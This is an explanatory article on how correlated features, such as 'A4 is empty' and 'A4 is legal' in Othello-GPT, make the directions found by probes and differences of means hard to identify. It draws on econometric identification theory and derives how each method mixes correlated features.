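# Multicollinearity and the identifiability of feature attributions in neural network internals

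## What is a feature direction, and why do correlated features make it ambiguous?

A feature direction is a vector in the space of a neural network's internal activity that researchers associate with a property of the input or output, such as the sentiment of a sentence or the presence of a ruler in a medical photograph. Researchers use feature directions to monitor networks, change their behaviour and explain particular outputs. These uses all depend on the assumption that a given vector goes with one property rather than another. That assumption is hard to check when two properties nearly always occur together, because the same measurements fit several ways of pairing vectors with properties. Statisticians call this problem multicollinearity when it occurs in regression analysis. If some explanatory variables are exactly or nearly linear combinations of the others, the data contain little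 information about the separate contribution of each.

### Othello-GPT and the basic terms

A small network called Othello-GPT illustrates the problem. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained it on 20 million games of Othello, a board game in which two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 grid. Each move must trap at least one line of opposing discs, which then change colour. The network is a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. It was trained only to predict the next move from lists of randomly chosen legal moves, without being given the board or the rules. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. Li and colleagues could also recover the contents of each square from the network's internal activity, but they needed nonlinear classifiers to do so. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg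 (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, then showed that linear classifiers suffice if the labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty", relative to the player about to move. These classifiers reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% for linear classifiers that used the labels "black", "white" and "empty".

At every move, each layer of Othello-GPT produces an activation x, a vector of 512 numbers. This is the value at that layer of the residual stream, a running sum to which every component of the transformer adds its output. After the last layer, a fixed matrix converts the activation into one score for each candidate next move. Each move has its own column in the matrix, called its unembedding vector, and its score is the dot product of that column with the activation.

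The feature "A4 is empty" is true or false at each point in a game, depending on whether the square A4 is occupied. A linear probe for this feature is a linear classifier that predicts the label from the activation x. It multiplies each of the 512 numbers in x by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. The difference of means is a cruder method that subtracts the average activation when A4 is occupied from the average when it is empty. Both methods give a vector v, which we scale to length one. Projecting x onto v means taking the dot product v·x, which measures how far the activation lies in that direction. Steering adds a multiple of v to the activation while the network runs, to test whether its moves change as though A4 had become empty. Erasure removes information from the activation. Its simplest form subtracts the projection, leaving x − (v·x)v, which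 has no component along v. Fuller versions remove everything that any probe of a given class could use.

Researchers use the word "feature" loosely. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four senses in current work, including single neurons, linear directions and the units of a sparse autoencoder, a network trained without labels to reconstruct activations from a few active units. It is clearer to use "feature" for the property and "feature direction" for the vector, because the difficulty is matching a property to its vector.

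### An empty square and a legal move

In Othello, a move to A4 is legal only if A4 is empty and at least one line from it has one or more opposing discs followed directly by one of the player's own. The features "A4 is empty" and "A4 is legal" therefore occur in only three of four combinations, because an occupied square is never a legal move. The two features also become harder to tell apart as the game goes on because, as Nanda and colleagues point out, an empty square is more likely to be legal late in the game.

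Suppose a researcher fits a probe for "A4 is empty" and it is right 99% of the time. The probe's vector may track only emptiness, or it may also include part of whatever vector tracks legality, since "empty" is the correct label in every position where A4 is a legal move. The difference of means between empty and occupied positions can mix the two in the same way, because all the positions where A4 is legal are in the empty group.

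In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda expected the "A4 is empty" direction to have a positive cosine similarity with the unembedding vector for A4. This overlap would be useful to the network because A4 being empty counts in favour of moving there. But he also listed reasons why two directions might overlap even if the overlap had no use. One is superposition, in which the network stores more features than the activation has dimensions, so their directions can't all be perpendicular. Another is that a probe may pick up correlated features. A corner square can be occupied only if at least one of its three neighbours is, so a probe for the corner may also pick up the neighbours, regardless of what the network does with them.

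Whether two features are correlated, meaning that they tend to occur together in the data, is separate from whether their directions overlap, meaning that they are not perpendicular. A network could store two highly correlated features along perpendicular vectors, or two unrelated features along nearly parallel ones. So a cosine similarity of, say, 0.4 between an "empty" probe and the unembedding vector for A4 has at least two possible explanations. It may reflect the network's own geometry, or it may come from the correlated labels on which the researcher fitted the probe.

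The whole board and the player to move determine whether A4 is a legal move, so no two positions can differ only in the legality of A4. But legality depends on combinations of squares and is not a weighted sum of the labels of individual squares, so a linear regression can in principle assign it its own vector. Whether it can do so with the available games is a question of identification, that is, of whether unlimited data of the same kind would determine the answer.

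### Readable, separate, relied on

"Layer 5 represents whether A4 is empty" can mean that the feature can be read from the activation, that it has its own direction, or that the network relies on it. Each claim needs different evidence, and a probe's accuracy is direct evidence only for the first.

Readability is the easiest to establish. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) reports board-state probes and legality probes on the same layer of an Othello-GPT. The linear board-state probe scores 99.4% on held-out games. At the output end of the network, legality is almost certain to be readable if the network plays legal moves, because the move scores are linear functions of the final activation. Nanda found log-probabilities of around −2 for legal moves and −11 for illegal ones.

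A probe can also appear to read one feature when it is relying on another that correlates with it. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares probes on Othello-GPT's activations with probes that receive only a record of where each disc was placed, without later flips. For the labels black, white and empty, the placement record gave 76.8% accuracy and the activations 74.5%, so disc placement alone could explain the activation probe's accuracy. For the labels mine, yours and empty, the figures were 80.8% and 98.6%. Only the second comparison is evidence that the network computes the flips. Without the placement record for comparison, the 74.5% accuracy would still look like a fairly good result.

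A feature has its own direction if the activation moves along a particular vector when that feature changes and the others stay fixed. A probe's high accuracy does not show this. *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025) notes, in discussing Othello-GPT, that linear probes measure how accessible a feature is but "do not disentangle overlapping or compositional features". There is some evidence that the network represents emptiness and legality separately. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes one learned unit for "c-3 is empty" and another for "b-3 is legal". However, those units concern different squares and come from different components, so they do not show whether the network separates the two features for a single square.

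Two features can be read separately even if their directions are not orthogonal, as long as the directions are not parallel. Some third vector is then perpendicular to the first direction but not to the second, so a readout along it changes with the second feature but not the first. The best vector for reading a feature generally differs from the vector along which the feature moves the activation. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) treats two features as entangled whenever their directions are not orthogonal, on the grounds that moving along one then changes the other. It cites language models in which steering towards positive sentiment also lowered the rate of refusing harmful requests. The orthogonality criterion is right if each feature is read by projecting onto its own direction, but features can also be read along other vectors.

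Reliance concerns what the network does with the information. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, make the same distinction for brains. They count activity that carries information as a representation only if other regions read the information out and it goes on to affect behaviour. Interpretability researchers disagree about whether to include this requirement in their definitions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a feature as a structure that is both "predictive of, and causally relevant to" a concept. By that definition, a probe alone cannot establish that a structure is a feature. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, recommend treating probe results only as hypotheses to test with causal experiments.

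Such experiments do distinguish between the claims. Elazar and colleagues removed the directions a probe had found and measured how much the model's performance changed, as summarised in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026). *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) breaks activations into sparse-autoencoder units and finds that ablating units used by both the probe and the model flips the output far more often than ablating the same number of units used only by the probe. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (2026) finds that, with side effects held equal, the direction that best steers a concept differs from the one that best predicts it.

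If a feature vector is ambiguous, the results of intervening with it are ambiguous too. Suppose a researcher adds the "A4 is empty" vector late in Othello-GPT and the score for A4 rises. Later layers may have used the information that A4 was empty. Or the vector may have contained a component of A4's unembedding vector, which would raise the score by simple addition even if the network never used that information.

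### Two regressions

Most methods for finding a feature direction amount to one of two regressions, which run in opposite directions. Write E for the label "A4 is empty" and L for "A4 is legal", each 0 or 1. The decoding regression predicts the feature from the activation:

E ≈ k + w·x

Here k is a constant and w is the decoding direction, or filter. A linear probe is a regression of this type. The encoding regression predicts the activation from the features:

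x ≈ c + E·a + L·b

The vector c is a baseline, and a and b are the encoding directions, or patterns, of the two features. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) illustrate the distinction between patterns and filters with a two-channel brain recording. One channel records a signal plus a disturbance such as the heartbeat, and the other records the disturbance alone. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the signal perfectly, so the best filter is (1, −1). The pattern is (1, 0), because the signal is present only in the first channel. Reading the filter as a map of the signal would wrongly place it in the second channel too.

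In the decoding regression, the correlated regressors are neurons, the 512 coordinates of x. Kriegeskorte and Douglas stress that a neuron's weight reflects what it adds given all the others. A neuron with no information about A4 can get a large weight because it helps cancel noise, and a penalty that favours few nonzero weights may arbitrarily keep one of two equally informative neurons and drop the other. When some neurons are nearly linear combinations of the rest, many different filters predict almost equally well. This ambiguity would remain even if emptiness were statistically independent of every other feature. Correlated features cause a separate problem. If the activation is noisy, traces of legality are useful evidence that a square is empty, so a filter that uses them predicts better. It is a mistake to read that filter as the direction of emptiness, even though it correctly solves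 the probe's prediction problem.

In the encoding regression, the correlated regressors are the features E and L. If every empty square in the data were also legal, the two columns would be identical and the data would determine only the sum a + b. Recording more neurons would not help, because each neuron is another outcome to predict from the same two columns. Separating a from b would require positions in which A4 is empty but not legal.

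A researcher who leaves L out runs an encoding regression on E alone. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) shows that for a yes-or-no label, this regression gives exactly the difference between the two classes' mean activations. In the paper's tests on image classifiers, the researchers had inserted the features themselves, so they knew the true direction. The difference of means was closer to that direction than the probe's filter was, though the filter separated the classes better. However, the paper's two-dimensional demonstration draws the distracting signals independently of the feature. Legality depends strongly on emptiness, so when the regression omits L, a also includes L's contribution to the activation.

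Even ample data and a complete regression leave one choice to the researcher. Kriegeskorte and Douglas warn against the "feature fallacy", a term they take from Diedrichsen: treating a model's good fit as evidence for the particular features in it, when other sets of features span the same space and fit just as well. Othello supplies a case. Replace "A4 is empty" with "A4 is empty but not legal", and call the new label U. Since legal squares are always empty, E = U + L, and the encoding regression becomes

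x ≈ c + U·a + L·(a + b)

It makes the same predictions as the original for every position. But just relabelling the other feature has changed the vector for "A4 is legal" from b to a + b.

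## When can two correlated causes be separated at all?

In the Othello regression, relabelling one feature changed the vector for another, although every prediction stayed the same. Economists met this kind of ambiguity early in the twentieth century, when they tried to infer the behaviour of buyers and sellers from market records, and the theory they developed applies to any regression. Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, split inference into two steps. The first goes from a finite sample to the probability distribution that produced it, and becomes more accurate with more data. The second goes from that distribution to the causes behind it, such as a demand curve. Identification concerns the second step. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, a survey of the term's many uses, roughly describes a parameter as identified if we would know its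 value once we knew the population from which the data come. Two parameter values that imply the same population are observationally equivalent, and no estimator can distinguish them.

### Supply, demand and rainfall

Suppose we record the price p and the quantity q of a crop each year. Buyers want less of it at higher prices and farmers supply more:

q = −p + u (demand)

q = p + v (supply)

Here u and v are unobserved shifts, such as changes in taste or in the cost of labour. Each record is the point where that year's two lines cross, so the records form a cloud in which neither line is visible.

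To show that more data would not help, Koopmans imagines a prankster who knows the true equations. The prankster adds two thirds of the demand equation to one third of the supply equation and presents the result, q = −p/3 + u′, as demand. He then adds two fifths of demand to three fifths of supply and presents the result, q = p/5 + v′, as supply. Here u′ and v′ are mixtures of u and v. The false demand curve slopes down and the false supply curve slopes up, as they should. Both equations hold exactly for every record, because anything that satisfies the true equations also satisfies their weighted sums. But the false demand curve implies that raising the price by 3 would cut purchases by 1, when it would really cut them by 3.

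Now suppose that rain increases the harvest but has no direct effect on what buyers want. With r for rainfall, supply becomes q = p + 2r + v, and solving the two equations gives

p = −r + (u − v)/2

q = r + (u + v)/2

If rainfall is independent of u and v, each extra unit of rain lowers the price by 1 and raises the quantity by 1 on average. The ratio of these changes, −1, is the slope of the demand curve. A mixture of the two equations can no longer be mistaken for the demand equation, because it would contain a rainfall term that demand does not have. It can still be mistaken for the supply equation, which already contains rainfall. To identify supply as well, we would need a variable that shifts only demand, such as consumers' income.

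This argument assumes that rain does not directly affect demand, which the records cannot establish. It also assumes that rain affects supply, which we can check by seeing whether the price varies with rainfall. For two correlated features in a network, the counterpart of rainfall is anything that changes one feature without changing the other. Researchers intervene on activations to try to produce such a change.

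Koopmans generalised the argument to systems of any size. In a system of G equations, an equation is identifiable only if it leaves out at least G − 1 of the variables (the order condition). The variables it leaves out must also appear in the other equations with coefficients that are not redundant (the rank condition for such systems). He applied these rules to a dispute between the economists Ezekiel and Klein about whether splitting total investment into housing, equipment and other categories would identify the investment equation. Splitting helps only if some categories have explanatory variables that the others lack. Splitting an activation into more neurons fails to separate two features for much the same reason.

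Koopmans also explains that predicting quantity from price does not require identification if the market goes on working as before, because the statistical relation in the records is enough. Identification matters when the system changes, for instance through a new tax, because the old relation may then break down. Similarly, the statistical relation is enough for a probe running on data like its training data, but identification matters for steering and erasure because they change the system.

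### The rank condition

Regression models of features are simpler than a market, because researchers assume that influence runs one way:

y = Xβ + ε

Here y is the outcome, each column of X is an explanatory variable, β contains the coefficients and ε is noise unrelated to X. In the encoding regression, y is one coordinate of the activation, and the columns of X are a constant and feature labels such as E and L. The symbols x₁ and x₂ then stand for features, not activations.

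The data identify β exactly when X has full column rank, meaning that no column is a linear combination of the others. If some column is a linear combination of the others, there is a nonzero vector d with Xd = 0. Then X(β + d) = Xβ, so β and β + d give the same prediction in every case. If X has full column rank, no such d exists, so X′X is invertible and least squares gives a unique estimate, (X′X)⁻¹X′y.

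In *Identification in Parametric Models*, Rothenberg (1971) extended this condition beyond linear regression by showing that, under weak regularity conditions, a parameter is locally identified if and only if the information matrix is nonsingular. Local identification means that no nearby value implies the same distribution of data as the true one. The information matrix measures how sharply the likelihood of the data falls as the parameters move from their true values. In a linear regression with normal noise, its block for β is X′X divided by the noise variance, so Rothenberg's condition reduces to X having full column rank. Nonlinear models can be identified locally but not globally. In Lewbel's example y = (x − θ)² + e, two different values of θ can fit if we know only that the noise e averages zero.

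Even when two causes are exactly collinear, the data can identify some combinations of their coefficients. Suppose that x₂ always equals x₁ and the true equation is y = 3x₁ + x₂. The data then follow y = 4x₁, so the coefficient pairs (4, 0), (0, 4) and (104, −100) fit as well as (3, 1). Every pair that fits adds up to 4, so the data identify β₁ + β₂ but neither coefficient separately. In general, a weighted sum c·β is identified if c·d = 0 for every d that satisfies Xd = 0. Koopmans gives a market example in which demand depends on this year's income and last year's, and supply depends on neither. The data then identify the ratio of the two income coefficients but not the slope of demand.

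A combination of coefficients can be identified and meaningful even when the individual coefficients are not identified. In the Othello regression, a + b describes how the activation changes when a square goes from occupied to empty and legal.

### What a coefficient uses

Features are more often nearly collinear than exactly collinear. Knowing which part of the data a coefficient depends on helps explain what happens in that case. Frisch and Waugh (1933) identified that part in *Partial Time Regressions as Compared with Individual Trends*, while examining a dispute about trends. Some economists subtracted a straight-line trend from each series before running a regression. Others kept the original series and added time as an explanatory variable, which they believed gave truer coefficients. Frisch and Waugh proved that the two methods give identical coefficients.

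Michael Lovell later extended the result from time trends to any set of variables, and it is now called the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem. One can find the coefficient of x₁ by regressing x₁ on all the other explanatory variables and then regressing y on the residuals. The coefficient therefore uses only the part of x₁ that the other variables do not predict.

Frisch and Waugh illustrated their proof with seven invented cases:

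| t | x | y | x minus its trend | y minus its trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −5 | 6 | −0.61 | −0.43 |
| −2 | −3 | 5 | −0.07 | 0.71 |
| −1 | −2 | 1 | −0.54 | −1.14 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1 | −3 | −0.46 | −0.86 |
| 2 | 4 | −5 | 1.07 | −0.71 |
| 3 | 3 | −6 | −1.39 | 0.43 |

The products of the last two columns add up to 3.857, and the squares of the detrended x values add up to 7.964, so the coefficient is 3.857/7.964, or 0.484. A regression of y on x and t together gives x the same coefficient. But the joint regression accounts for 96% of the variance in y, while the detrended regression accounts for only 25% of the variance in y that remains after detrending. Frisch and Waugh warned against treating the higher correlation as a sign of a better method.

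The evidence for this coefficient is weak. The case at t = 0 contributes about half of the 7.964 and more than the full 3.857, since the other cases' contributions to the 3.857 sum to a negative number. If we drop that case and refit the regression, the coefficient becomes −0.25.

The variance inflation factor follows from the theorem. Write x̃₁ for the residuals of x₁ after regressing it on the other variables. The estimated coefficient is Σx̃₁y / Σx̃₁². If the noise is independent across cases with variance σ², the variance of this estimate is σ² / Σx̃₁². Let R² be the share of the variation in x₁ that the other variables predict. Then Σx̃₁² = (1 − R²) Σ(x₁ − x̄₁)², where x̄₁ is the mean of x₁, and so

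Var(β̂₁) = [σ² / Σ(x₁ − x̄₁)²] × [1 / (1 − R²)]

The expression in the left-hand brackets is the variance we would get if x₁ were uncorrelated with the other variables. The VIF, 1/(1 − R²), multiplies this variance. In the seven cases above, t predicts 88% of the variation in x, so the VIF is 8.5. This multiplies the standard error by √8.5, or 2.9, bringing it to about 0.42, nearly as large as the coefficient.

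If A4 is empty in a share e of the positions and legal in a share l, the VIF for both "A4 is empty" and "A4 is legal" is e(1 − l)/(e − l). Suppose that, in 1,000 positions from late in the game, A4 is empty in 100 and legal in 90. The VIF is then 9.1. The denominator e − l is the share of positions in which A4 is empty but not legal, and there are only 10 of these. Separating the two features depends on the average activation in those 10 positions.

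### A shortage of information

When two explanatory variables have correlation ρ, regressing one on the other gives an R² of ρ². So n cases estimate a coefficient about as precisely as n(1 − ρ²) cases would if the variables were uncorrelated. At ρ = 0.99, 1,000 cases give about the same precision as 20 cases with uncorrelated variables. Matching the precision of 1,000 cases with uncorrelated variables would take about 50,000 cases.

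The econometrician Arthur Goldberger thought that textbooks made too much of multicollinearity. In a 1991 passage that Giles (2011) reprints, he remarks that they give it many pages but say little about the closely analogous problem of estimating a mean from a small sample. He suggests this may be because small samples lack an exotic name, and he offers "micronumerosity". His parody includes a test for the condition, which is to count the observations.

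Correlated explanatory variables do not violate any assumption of least squares. The estimates remain unbiased, and the standard errors correctly reflect the added uncertainty. The blog post *Goldberger Explains Why My Referee Was Wrong* describes multicollinearity and micronumerosity as "features of the data that tend to create justified uncertainty". On this view, the common rules of thumb that reject any variance inflation factor (VIF) above 5 or 10 are misguided. A million cases with a VIF of 50 estimate a coefficient about as precisely as 20,000 cases with uncorrelated variables. If the standard error is too large, the remedy is more data, preferably cases in which one feature varies without the other. Ridge and lasso penalties change the regression's estimates, but they do not add such cases.

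Goldberger's argument is right as long as the explanatory variables are measured accurately. Frisch (1934), in *Statistical Confluence Analysis by Means of Complete Regression Systems*, was concerned with data in which they are not. He starts with three variables that obey two exact linear relations, so all the observations lie on a line. A line does not determine a plane, so the formulas for the plane's coefficients give 0/0. But if small measurement errors push the points off the line, the same formulas give definite numbers, each one error divided by another. Frisch called this "fictitious determinateness" and believed it made nonsense of a substantial part of recent regression work on economic data.

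A larger sample does not solve Frisch's problem. Suppose that two features are always equal and have variance 1, and that their true coefficients are 1 and 3. A researcher measures both with independent errors, whose variance is 0.01 for the first feature and 0.03 for the second. The two measured columns differ, so the rank condition holds. With unlimited data, least squares gives coefficients of 2.98 and 0.99, almost the reverse of the true values, because the column with less error gets more weight. The standard errors still shrink towards zero as the sample grows. This matters little for Othello, where the rules determine every label exactly, but it matters more for concepts such as sentiment or truthfulness, whose labels come from human annotators or other models.

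### Leaving a feature out

One tempting response to a high VIF is to drop one of the variables. Suppose the true equation is y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + ε, and we regress y on x₁ alone. We can write x₂ as δx₁ plus a remainder uncorrelated with x₁, where δ is the slope from regressing x₂ on x₁. Substituting this into the true equation shows that the coefficient we estimate is

β₁ + β₂δ

The second term is the omitted-variable bias. It disappears only if x₂ has no effect or is uncorrelated with x₁, and collecting more data does not reduce it.

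In Frisch and Waugh's seven cases, regressing y on x alone gives a slope of −84/68, or −1.24, compared with 0.48 when t is included. The formula accounts for the difference, since the coefficient of t is −2.85, the slope of t on x is 0.60, and 0.48 − 2.85 × 0.60 equals −1.24 up to rounding. Dropping t reverses the sign of the estimate but also lowers its standard error from 0.42 to 0.31, so the estimate looks more certain.

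Including a variable is not always right, though. Frisch and Waugh give the example of sugar, whose price might fall steadily for years and so cause a long rise in consumption. An economist who removes the trends also removes part of the effect of price. Lewbel discusses a regression that tests whether employers pay women less than men. The wages on offer influence which occupations people choose, so a regression that controls for occupation would not measure the full effect.

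The regression on E and L raises a similar difficulty. If the network computes legality partly from emptiness, the vector a, estimated with L held fixed, excludes whatever emptiness contributes through legality. Whether to include L depends on whether the researcher wants the total change in the activation that comes with an emptied square or only the part specific to emptiness.

### Missing combinations

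A regression can satisfy the rank condition even when some combinations of features never occur. Lewbel describes the relevant requirement, the overlap condition, for medical or social treatments. To estimate the average effect of a treatment by comparing similar people, we need both treated and untreated people at every value of the background variables. If everyone over 80 receives the treatment, there are no untreated people of that age to compare them with.

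Suppose a network scores photographs of skin lesions for malignancy. In the data, the average score is 1 for benign lesions without a ruler, 3 for benign lesions with a ruler and 6 for malignant lesions with a ruler. The data contain no malignant lesions without a ruler. The columns "ruler" and "malignant" are not collinear, so a regression separates them. It estimates that a ruler adds 2 to the score and malignancy adds 3, and it predicts a score of 1 + 3 = 4 for a malignant lesion without a ruler.

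But a network that responds to malignancy only when a ruler is present would fit the data equally well, and it would give the missing photographs a score of 1. Adding an interaction term to the regression would not help. Every malignant lesion in the data has a ruler, so the column "ruler and malignant" is identical to the column "malignant".

"A4 is empty" and "A4 is legal" follow the same pattern, with only three of the four combinations occurring. The rules exclude the fourth, a legal move to an occupied square. However, a researcher can produce roughly that kind of activation by adding the "legal" vector in a position where A4 is occupied. The regression contains no evidence about how the network will behave in that case.

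### Identification by functional form

The regression on lesion photographs filled in the missing combination by assuming that the two features have additive effects. Economists call this identification by functional form. The parameters are identified if the assumed form of the relation is correct, but may not be otherwise.

In a regression of y on x₁ and x₂ = x₁², we cannot change x₂ while holding x₁ fixed. The data still identify both coefficients if x₁ takes enough different values, because the two columns are then linearly independent. But this assumes that x₁ has a straight-line effect. If its effect is curved, the coefficient of x₂ will absorb the curvature. And if x₁ takes only the values 0 and 1, then x₁² = x₁ and the two columns are identical. Lewbel makes the general point that if one variable is a function of another, the data usually cannot separate their effects without restrictions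 on the form of the relation.

Such restrictions can make an otherwise unidentified curve identifiable. Lewbel's example is the market in which income shifts demand and nothing observable shifts supply alone. If both curves are straight lines, only supply is identified. If supply is quadratic and demand is still a straight line, both are identified under some mild further assumptions. As income shifts the demand line, the supply curve crosses it at different points along its length, and the slope of demand can be worked out from these points. The method fails if income takes only the values 0 and 1.

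The "A4 is legal" vector in Othello is also identified this way. A regression on the contents of all 64 squares, labelled relative to the player to move, can separate legality from them only if the squares contribute additively to the activation. If the network also represents a combination such as "A4 is empty and B4 holds an opposing disc", and the regression has no column for it, part of that combination's vector will be attributed to legality because the two are correlated. At the other extreme, a regression flexible enough to give every board its own activation would leave nothing for legality to explain.

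Lewbel recommends combining functional form with other sources of identification, such as randomisation, and checking whether the estimates agree. Frisch held a similar view of statistical evidence in general. In a passage that Koopmans (1936) quotes, he denies that any statistical technique can settle questions of significance, and says the ultimate test must be "a network of conclusions and cross checks".

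### When the data fix only a range

Data that do not identify a parameter may still rule out some of its values. This is called partial identification, or set identification, and Lewbel traces it to Frisch (1934). In one of Lewbel's examples, a survey records what share of their budgets people spend on food, and we want to know the average share they spend on clothing. If food takes 30% on average, clothing takes somewhere between 0% and 70%. A larger survey would measure the 30% more precisely but would not narrow the range for clothing.

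Measurement error can also leave a range of possible slopes. Suppose x and y both contain random errors, unrelated to each other and to the true values. Regressing y on x gives a slope that is too close to zero, because the errors in x dilute the relation. Regressing x on y and inverting the result gives a slope that is too steep. If both variables have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8, the true slope lies between 0.8 and 1/0.8, or 1.25.

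Exact collinearity leaves a wider set of possible coefficients. When x₂ = x₁ and the coefficients add up to 4, the possible pairs form an infinite line. If we also know that neither coefficient is negative, each must lie between 0 and 4. Such knowledge is hard to get for feature directions, because we have no obvious reason to expect the 512 coordinates of a vector such as a to have particular signs.

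Lewbel suggests finding out which assumptions would identify the parameter exactly, then dropping the least defensible ones to see how much the set of possible values expands. In the lesion example, the additive model gives malignant lesions without a ruler an average score of 4. If we assume only that neither malignancy nor a ruler ever lowers the score, that average must be between 1, the score for benign lesions without a ruler, and 6, the score for malignant lesions with one. If we drop that assumption too, we can't bound the average from the photographs.

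## What do probe weights and differences of means recover when features are correlated?

The omitted-variable formula holds for every coordinate of an activation, so we can work out which vector each common method finds when two features are correlated. A small model is enough. Let b be the label of a board feature, such as "A4 is empty", and l the label of a legal-move feature, such as "A4 is legal". Each label is 0 or 1, each equals 1 half the time, and their correlation is ρ. The activation, which we now write as h, is

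h = v_b·b + v_l·l + noise

Here v_b and v_l are the encoding directions of the two features. The noise has mean zero and is independent of both labels. We leave out the constant baseline because it does not affect the results. All four combinations of b and l occur when ρ is strictly between −1 and 1, which makes this an easier case than Othello.

### The difference of means

When b = 1, the label l equals 1 with probability (1 + ρ)/2. When b = 0, that probability is (1 − ρ)/2. The average of l is therefore higher by ρ in the first group, and the difference of means for b is

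v_b + ρ·v_l

By the same argument, the difference of means for l is v_l + ρ·v_b. The second term is the omitted-variable bias, so more data does not remove it.

Suppose v_b and v_l are perpendicular and both have length 1. The dot product of the two differences of means is then 2ρ, and each has squared length 1 + ρ², so the cosine between them is

2ρ/(1 + ρ²)

| Correlation ρ | Cosine between the two differences of means | Cosine of each with its own encoding direction | VIF |
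|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.995 | 1.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 1.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.994 | 0.74 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 0.99995 | 0.71 | 50 |

Two separate representations can therefore look like one. If the network represented only b, so that v_l was zero, both differences of means would lie along v_b and their cosine would be 1. At ρ = 0.9, two perpendicular representations give a cosine of 0.994, and sampling error could easily hide the difference.

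The encoding directions may also overlap in the network itself. If they have equal length and cosine c, the cosine between the differences of means is (t + c)/(1 + tc), where t = 2ρ/(1 + ρ²) and ρ is the correlation between the labels. For example, if ρ = 0.5 and the measured cosine between the differences of means is 0.4, then c ≈ −0.59, so the encoding directions point partly in opposite directions despite the positive measured cosine.

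The mixing is worse when the other feature has the longer vector. If ρ = 0.5, the directions are perpendicular, and v_l is three times as long as v_b, the difference of means for b has a cosine of 0.55 with v_b and 0.83 with v_l, so the vector labelled "empty" is closer to the legality direction. In the extreme case where the network does not represent b at all, the difference of means for b is ρ·v_l, and projecting onto it still predicts b correctly about 95% of the time if ρ is 0.9 and there is little noise.

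If the labels are not balanced, we replace ρ with the difference in the average of l between the two groups. In the earlier example of 1,000 late positions, A4 was empty in 100 and legal in 90. The difference of means for "empty" includes 0.9 times the vector for "legal", and the difference for "legal" includes 0.99 times the vector for "empty". If the encoding vectors were perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between these estimates would be 0.998.

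### Regressing on both labels

Write u_b and u_l for the two differences of means. They are two equations in two unknown vectors, and solving them gives

v_b = (u_b − ρ·u_l)/(1 − ρ²)

A regression of h on both labels makes this correction and recovers v_b in a large enough sample. But when ρ is 0.99, the formula subtracts two nearly equal vectors and multiplies the difference, including any sampling error, by the variance inflation factor (VIF), which is about 50.

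For example, suppose v_b and v_l are perpendicular with length 1, and the noise has a total variance of 10 over all coordinates. With 1,000 cases and ρ = 0.99, the regression estimate of v_b typically has a cosine of about 0.58 with the true vector. The difference of means has a higher cosine, about 0.70, even though it is biased. With 100,000 cases, the regression estimate reaches 0.99, while the difference of means stays at 0.71.

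The cosine between the two regression estimates can also mislead. Their errors are negatively correlated because when the regression wrongly credits part of the activation to b, it mostly takes that part from l. With 1,000 cases in this example, the estimates of two perpendicular vectors have a typical cosine of about −0.66, while the differences of means have a cosine close to 1. A researcher who looked only at the cosines could conclude from the regression that the network stores the features as opposites, or from the differences of means that it stores them as one.

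### What a probe's weights add

A linear probe solves a different problem. A least-squares probe chooses a constant k and a weight vector w to minimise the average of (b − k − w·h)². Setting the derivatives to zero gives Σw = Cov(h, b), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations and Cov(h, b) lists each neuron's covariance with the label. If Σ is invertible, then

w = Σ⁻¹Cov(h, b)

For a yes-or-no label b, the covariance Cov(h, b) between the activations h and the label is proportional to the difference of means. The probe's weight vector is therefore proportional to the difference of means multiplied by Σ⁻¹, the inverse of the activations' covariance matrix. This multiplication reduces the weight on directions where activations vary a lot and increases it where they vary little. The two vectors point the same way if all neurons are uncorrelated and have equal variance, which is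 rare.

Haufe and colleagues give an example with two channels, which we can think of as two neurons. The class means are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so the second neuron alone carries no information about the class. Within each class, the neurons have variances of 1.02 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30. The best linear classifier has weights proportional to (1, 2), so it puts twice as much weight on the second neuron as on the first.

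The noise in the two neurons tends to have opposite signs, so adding twice the second neuron to the first reduces the noise variance from 1.02 to 0.42 while leaving the gap between the classes at 3. The correlation between the readout and the class label therefore rises from 0.83 to 0.92.

Correlated features add a second effect. Suppose again that v_b and v_l are perpendicular with length 1, and that every coordinate has independent noise of variance s². The probe for b is then proportional to

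(1 − ρ² + 4s²)·v_b + 4s²ρ·v_l

Without noise, the second term vanishes and the probe recovers v_b exactly. As the noise grows, the ratio of the two coefficients approaches ρ, the same as in the difference of means. At ρ = 0.9, the weight on v_l is 16% of the weight on v_b when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and 76% when it is 0.5. How much probe weights mix correlated features therefore depends on the noise, and can differ between layers even if the encoding directions are the same.

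If features b and l have overlapping encoding directions v_b and v_l and there is no noise, the probe for b must cancel the contribution of l. Within the plane of v_b and v_l, its weight vector is therefore perpendicular to v_l, and the weight vector of the probe for l is likewise perpendicular to v_b. If the encoding directions have a cosine of c, the two probes have a cosine of −c, so a negative cosine between probes can come from features whose encoding directions point partly the same way.

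Haufe and colleagues proved that if the columns of W are filters and Σ_ŝ is the covariance matrix of their outputs, the corresponding patterns are ΣWΣ_ŝ⁻¹. They tested this formula on 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels, in which a distractor six times as strong as the signal had its own spatial pattern. The patterns computed this way had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 with the true pattern. The logistic-regression weights themselves reached a correlation of 0.44 with it, or at most 0.76 with a weight penalty.

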